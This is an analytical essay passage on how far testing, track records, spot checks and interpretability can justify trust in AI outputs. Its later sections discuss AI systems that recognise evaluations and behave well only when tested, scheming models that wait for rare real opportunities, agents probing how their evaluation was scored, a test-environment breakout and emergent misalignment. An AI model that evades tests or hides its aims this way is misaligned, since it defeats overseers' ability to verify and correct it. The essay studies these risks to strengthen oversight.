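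Results from a small trial are most likely to hold at a larger scale when the same process operates at both scales. A chemist who knows how fast an enzyme breaks down plastic in one litre can predict fairly well how fast it will do so in a thousand litres at the same temperature and mixing. TeGenero's monkeys lacked the process that harmed the volunteers, so giving the antibody to a hundred times as many monkeys would not have revealed the danger.

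Small trials can also mislead if there is a threshold between trial conditions and those in real use. Suppose the microbe's numbers fall by 10% a week in the cool soil of a test vial. A million bacteria become about 4,000 after a year, and the company might conclude that the microbe dies out by itself. But if a warmer part of the landfill lets the numbers grow by 10% a week, the same million become about 142 million after a year, even though the conditions may differ only slightly. Testers can look for such thresholds by varying the temperature and moisture in sealed vials, if they know which conditions matter.

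People can also check whether the theory behind a safety estimate correctly predicts smaller, more common events, as Ord and colleagues recommend. If a model of the landfill implies that resistance will almost never spread beyond the site, it should also predict how often genes pass between neighbouring bacteria in a vial. If they pass a hundred times more often than predicted, nobody should trust the model's estimate for the landfill. A correct prediction supports the estimate less strongly than a wrong one undermines it, because the landfill may have processes that the vial doesn't.

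An AI system, unlike a microbe or a bomb, may recognise a trial and behave differently in it. Running more trials then helps much less, because the system could pass them all by recognising them. A hostile AI could also design a microbe with the trials in mind. If it knew that the company watches each microbe for 90 days, it would have a reason to choose a harm that takes longer to appear. Varying the length and conditions of trials without telling the AI would make this harder.

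Staged testing therefore works best for artifacts that people can confine, whose effects grow smoothly with scale, and whose designer isn't trying to get past the tests. Many useful AI outputs meet these conditions, including most chips, drugs and enzymes used in tanks. For a very capable AI system, the value of staged testing depends largely on how much capability increases between stages. If Yudkowsky is right to expect a sudden jump past the point where failures are survivable, a long series of successful trials below that point would give no warning of it.

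## Whether a good track record can replace checking

Patients who can't judge an operation usually judge the surgeon instead, and people could do the same with an AI system. Even if an output has no certificate, is too advanced to review and is too dangerous to try out, they might use it because the system's earlier outputs turned out well.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes between *output-focused evaluation*, which examines the work itself, and *process-focused evaluation*, which examines whatever produced it. A physicist can judge a string theory textbook by reading it and trying to follow the claims. Someone who knows no physics can still look at the authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews.

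Most judgements depend partly on checking the output and partly on what we know about its source. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unable to invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would prove very little. A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that a programmer has deliberately hidden. The review is good enough if the manager has separate reasons to think the programmer isn't hiding any.

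### How a novice can judge an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence, and people could look for each of them in an AI system:

- the arguments each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- credentials and other experts' ratings
- signs of bias or a conflict of interest
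- the expert's track record

An AI's arguments are risky evidence when it is more persuasive than its judges. Bias matters even among human experts. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of his five sources of evidence about experts. But a novice who can't tell whether an expert's answer is right today seems no better able to judge last year's answers. Goldman replies that some answers become easy to check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting such questions right must know something the novice doesn't, especially if each question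 had thousands of possible answers, so that guessing would have failed.

He admits that novices can rarely get hold of such records. A juror can't leave the courtroom to investigate how often each expert witness has been right. Developers can get an AI's record more easily, because they can ask it a million old questions and store every answer. But they can score an answer only if the correct one eventually becomes known.

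### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an AI system has completed n tasks without a failure, and the tasks are independent and equally risky. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

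p ≈ 3/n.

According to the *rule of three*, people can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% after 300 tasks without a failure. They need three million tasks without a failure to be equally confident that it is below one in a million.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

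Aircraft have to meet a much stricter standard. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, and they don't consider it excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, one system would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing to show that it meets this requirement.

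Running many copies at once shortens the wait. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. A computer that just met it would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 such computers running at once, the first failure would come after about 114 years on average. Such a test was impractical for aircraft computers in 1993, but a company can easily run 10,000 copies of an AI model.

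In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test set-up is right and the judge of the results can be trusted. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the upper limit that the rule of three gives for the failure rate doubles. If the judge can't recognise the kind of failure that matters, a clean record sets no limit on how often that failure happens, however many copies run. A track record therefore lets people rely on checks they did earlier or on other work, but it can't make up for checks that nobody can ever do.

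### What failure-free operation predicts

The rule of three gives an upper limit, but someone deciding whether to use a system wants to know how likely it is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this for an observer who starts with no other knowledge about the system. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of getting through a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has about a 91% chance of lasting another five weeks, a 50% chance of lasting another year, and a 9% chance of lasting another ten years.

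People usually know something besides the track record, such as who built the system and how. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but show that the other knowledge then has to provide nearly all of the confidence. An engineer who tests a system for 1,000 hours can conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they essentially believed that before the test.

For a source that produces separate items, the corresponding formula gives the chance that the next item is good, after n successes in n attempts, as (n + 1)/(n + 2). The odds are n + 1 to 1 in favour, so using the next item unchecked is worthwhile only if the possible loss is less than n + 1 times the benefit. For the designer of two hundred successful enzymes, the limit is 201 times the benefit. The plastic-eating microbe, with a possible loss of 1,000 times the benefit, would require a record of about 1,000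 successes with similar microbes and no failures.

These formulas assume that the system stays the same, but developers keep repairing it. Repairs help less and less because the most common faults show up first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so part of the old record no longer counts. An AI company that replaces its model every few months has this problem to a much greater degree.

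### What Waymo's record shows

By June 2026 self-driving cars had a record roughly as long as the one Kalra and Paddock calculated. In 2016 Google's test fleet had 55 cars, which had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, has since driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of about 58. Allowing for chance, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is still only about a seventh of the human rate.

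An independent study of roughly 50 million miles also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

This is about as good as a track record gets for serious crashes in these cities. It is less conclusive about deaths alone, because deaths are much rarer than serious injuries and Waymo counts the two together. The record also didn't exist when Waymo decided to start, so the company needed other grounds for thinking the cars were safe enough. Waymo describes the crash data as a retrospective check. Before releasing new software, it relies on a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence from tests.

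### Spot checks

People can fully evaluate a random sample of outputs instead of every output, and use the result to judge the rest. This is called a *spot check*. Suppose a company gives each output a 5% chance of an audit. If k of the outputs are bad, the chance that the audit includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. The table also shows what happens if reviewers miss half of the bad outputs they look at.

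| Bad outputs | Audit includes at least one | Reviewers notice at least one | Bad outputs never audited, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 9.5 |
| 60 | 95% | 78% | 57 |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 99% | 190 |

Spot checks are therefore a good way to find out that a source is unreliable. If 60 outputs are bad, the company will probably notice and can stop using the system. But reviewers will never see about 57 of the 60, so the company has to hold back the whole batch until the audit is complete. The audit will also miss any single bad output 95% of the time, which matters if one is enough for a disaster.

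Auditing the outputs that look most suspicious can help a lot. If an easy-to-run warning signal places half of all bad outputs among the most suspicious 5%, auditing that 5% gives a 50% chance of checking any particular bad output. The company should still audit some outputs at random, because an AI might learn to produce bad outputs that don't look suspicious.

### Why a thousand results may count as ten

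The rule of three assumes that results are independent. Results from one AI model usually aren't, because the same gap in its training can affect all of them. If n results each have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(variance of one result) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average is therefore as precise as one from n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, this is 1,000/100.9, or about ten. Even a million results would be equivalent to only about ten independent ones, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. As a rough guide, 1,000 such results without a failure put an upper bound of about 30% on the failure rate, compared with 0.3% if the results were independent.

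Goldman makes the same point about experts who agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, asking a hundred of them adds nothing to asking the guru. Independent experts are better, but even they tend to make the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini explain that when separate teams write programs for the same job, some inputs are hard for every team, so when one program fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Two AI models from different companies may fail on the same questions for this reason, and also because they learned from much of the same text.

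Developers can reduce the correlation between errors by varying the tasks. A hundred tax returns that each depend on a different rule could provide more evidence about the system than a thousand returns for similar families, which might all repeat one misunderstanding of the law. The varied returns would provide less evidence about any particular rule.

### Hurricane forecasts and plans without precedent

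AI hurricane forecasting shows how well a track record can work. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. A Google DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are now, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that the model also predicted the paths of that season's storms up to 6 September better than the center's official forecasts did, by as much as 30% five days ahead.

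Nobody can confirm a five-day forecast of a storm's path on the day it comes out, but within a week everyone can see where the storm went. People can therefore judge the model's accuracy without following its calculations. New forecasts come out every few hours, and each error is a distance, which gives more information than a pass or a fail. Dozens of forecasts for one storm are strongly correlated, but a season has many storms, and forecasters can also test a model on past ones.

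Forecasters can also score a prediction without acting on it, and the storm doesn't react to the forecast. The center could compare the AI's forecasts with real storms while still basing its warnings on other models, so it had a track record before anyone's safety depended on the AI.

A plan for releasing a self-reproducing organism has none of these advantages, and neither does a plan for making an AI system much more capable than any before it. For the first plan of its kind, n is zero, so the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives one half, which only expresses complete ignorance. People can point to the AI's success at other tasks, but then they have to decide which of those tasks were similar enough to count.

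Littlewood and Strigini describe that difficulty for ordinary software. An organisation's earlier products are evidence about its next one only if they all belong to the same population of similar products, and there is no accepted way to measure similarity. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building one that carries out the pilot's commands electronically. They don't know how much success with one should count towards the other, even though both are flight software and the same engineers might build both.

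### When the new cases are different

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases people test a system on and the cases they use it for. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Strigini, who points out that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo's 271 million miles, for example, are very weak evidence about driving in a blizzard, because the company says that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

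AI hurricane forecasting has a similar weakness. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all storms of categories 3 to 5 from an AI weather model's training data and tested it on category 5 storms. The model predicted much weaker storms than the real ones. It might have had an excellent record on ordinary storms and still have failed on the most dangerous ones. But when the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean region, the model could partly make up for this with what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. So whether a good record remains useful when conditions change depends on whether the new case works like cases in the system's training data.

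The danger is greater when people choose new cases because they differ from those in the AI's record. Companies want very capable AI mainly for problems nobody has solved, and those are the least like the problems in its record.

### A system that behaves well because it expects a test

Distribution shift can make a good track record misleading, and a strategic AI could also mislead people on purpose. Suppose that before testing, researchers give a model an 80% chance of being sound, a 10% chance of being careless and a 10% chance of being a schemer, which hides its aims and behaves well whenever it might be in a test. A careless model would fail 1% of tests, while a sound model or a schemer would pass them all. The model then passes 1,000 tests.

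A careless model would have had only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of doing that, so the researchers can practically rule out carelessness. But a schemer was just as likely to pass as a sound model. The chance that the model is sound rises to 89%, and the chance that it is a schemer also rises slightly, to 11%. Another million tests of the same kind would not change either figure.

This matters only if a model can recognise tests, and by 2025 several could do so fairly well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans and 50% for guessing.

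Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its users. The training reduced the share of tests in which o3 took covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model reasoned more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this reasoning made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use, though the researchers couldn't say how much.

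The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 paid attention to how their evaluation worked. METR investigated and concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers.

These results undermine the assumption that a model treats a test like any other task, and a clean record is reliable evidence only if that assumption holds. They don't show that current models are patient schemers. A model can mention that a scenario looks artificial and then behave as it would have anyway, and an AI that broke out of its test environment did little to hide it, leaving a message board full of evidence.

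### Tests that a model cannot tell from real work

One reply is to disguise the tests better, and the disguises don't have to be perfect. Suppose the schemer in the example fails to recognise one test in 100 and misbehaves whenever it thinks the situation is real. It would have about a one in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests, the same as the careless model.

A more patient schemer would be much harder to catch. If it acts on only one in 1,000 of the opportunities it thinks are real, it has about a 99% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. It might also wait for an opportunity too large for any test to imitate believably, such as a chance to take control of a country.

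Spot checks of real work avoid part of this problem because there is no artificial scenario to recognise. If the company picks the sample after the AI has handed in its work, the AI can't predict which outputs somebody will audit, only how likely an audit is. But if an AI plants a single disastrous flaw, a 5% audit has at least a 95% chance of missing it, so spot checks work best against systems that misbehave often.

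Varying the tests also helps catch ordinary flaws, because it makes the results less correlated and covers more of the situations the system might meet. But disguised tests teach a model that any situation could be a trick, which people may regret when they need its honest cooperation.

### Looking inside the model

Another reply is *interpretability*, the attempt to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it. Carlsmith calls this transparency. In the extreme case, researchers could tell what an AI is trying to do. They would then have strong evidence that it was trying its best to give them what they wanted, even if they couldn't judge its work. Weaker tools, which might only rule out certain kinds of deception, would still help.

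Interpretability can provide evidence that more of the same tests can't. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 80% of schemers and 5% of sound models. If it raises no alarm for the model that passed 1,000 tests, the chance that the model is a schemer falls from 11% to about 2.5%, and this one imperfect reading provides more evidence about scheming than the thousand tests did.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. Researchers then suppressed patterns inside the model that were associated with recognising tests, and misbehaviour became more common in some of the tests. This supports the worry that test results were too favourable, and shows a way to correct them without having to make the tests more realistic.

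The weak point is the 80% figure, which researchers have to measure on models they know are deceptive, usually ones they trained to deceive. A model that became deceptive on its own might represent its aims differently, and the detector could then miss it. So the detector needs a track record too, and that record can also be misleading under distribution shift. Carlsmith adds that a sufficiently capable AI might learn to manipulate its own internal states.

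### From tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation as a question about *generalisation*, meaning how behaviour learned on some tasks carries over to others. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They can train an AI only on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that an AI trained on levels 1 and 2 will do well at level 3.

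Experiments with known answers suggest that ability carries over fairly well from easy questions to hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained language models on easy questions, such as school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as university science. The models usually gained most of the improvement that training on hard questions would have given them. But they had already learned much of what they knew from earlier training on large amounts of text, so the easy questions may mainly have taught them to use that knowledge. The result may not extend to problems that nobody has solved, because no training text contains the solutions.

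Good conduct doesn't necessarily carry over from one area to another the way ability does. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. This is alarming but also useful, because it means that a problem in one area may show up in another that people can check.

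A model's good conduct on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to work people can't check. That depends on whether the model learned to aim for good work or for approval, and its record on tasks with clear answers can't show which. Developers also can't judge the work that would show whether training has carried over, as Bowkis and colleagues argue.

Researchers could rehearse the situation, though, by pretending that level 2 is beyond them. They would train the AI with graders who really can't judge its work, then have experts check what it did. If the AI cut corners where the graders couldn't notice, the researchers would know not to trust it at level 3. Carlsmith thinks behavioural evidence can be extremely powerful if developers can rule out scheming. A scheming AI could do honest work at level 2 because it expects experts to check, so he considers detecting and preventing scheming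 an especially important part of process-focused evaluation.

Like Leike, he wants AI researchers that are only about as good as the best human ones, which is a much smaller step beyond what people can check than a superintelligence would be.

How much confidence a good track record gives about harder tasks depends on the size of the step up in difficulty and on how many similar steps people have watched. Suppose good behaviour has carried over in all four earlier steps. Even if each step involved 100,000 tasks, these count as only four trials of whether good behaviour carries over, and Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a five-in-six chance that the next step will go well. Researchers who understood why the behaviour carried over could justify more confidence, just as astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2130 from the laws of motion without relying on a list of earlier eclipses.
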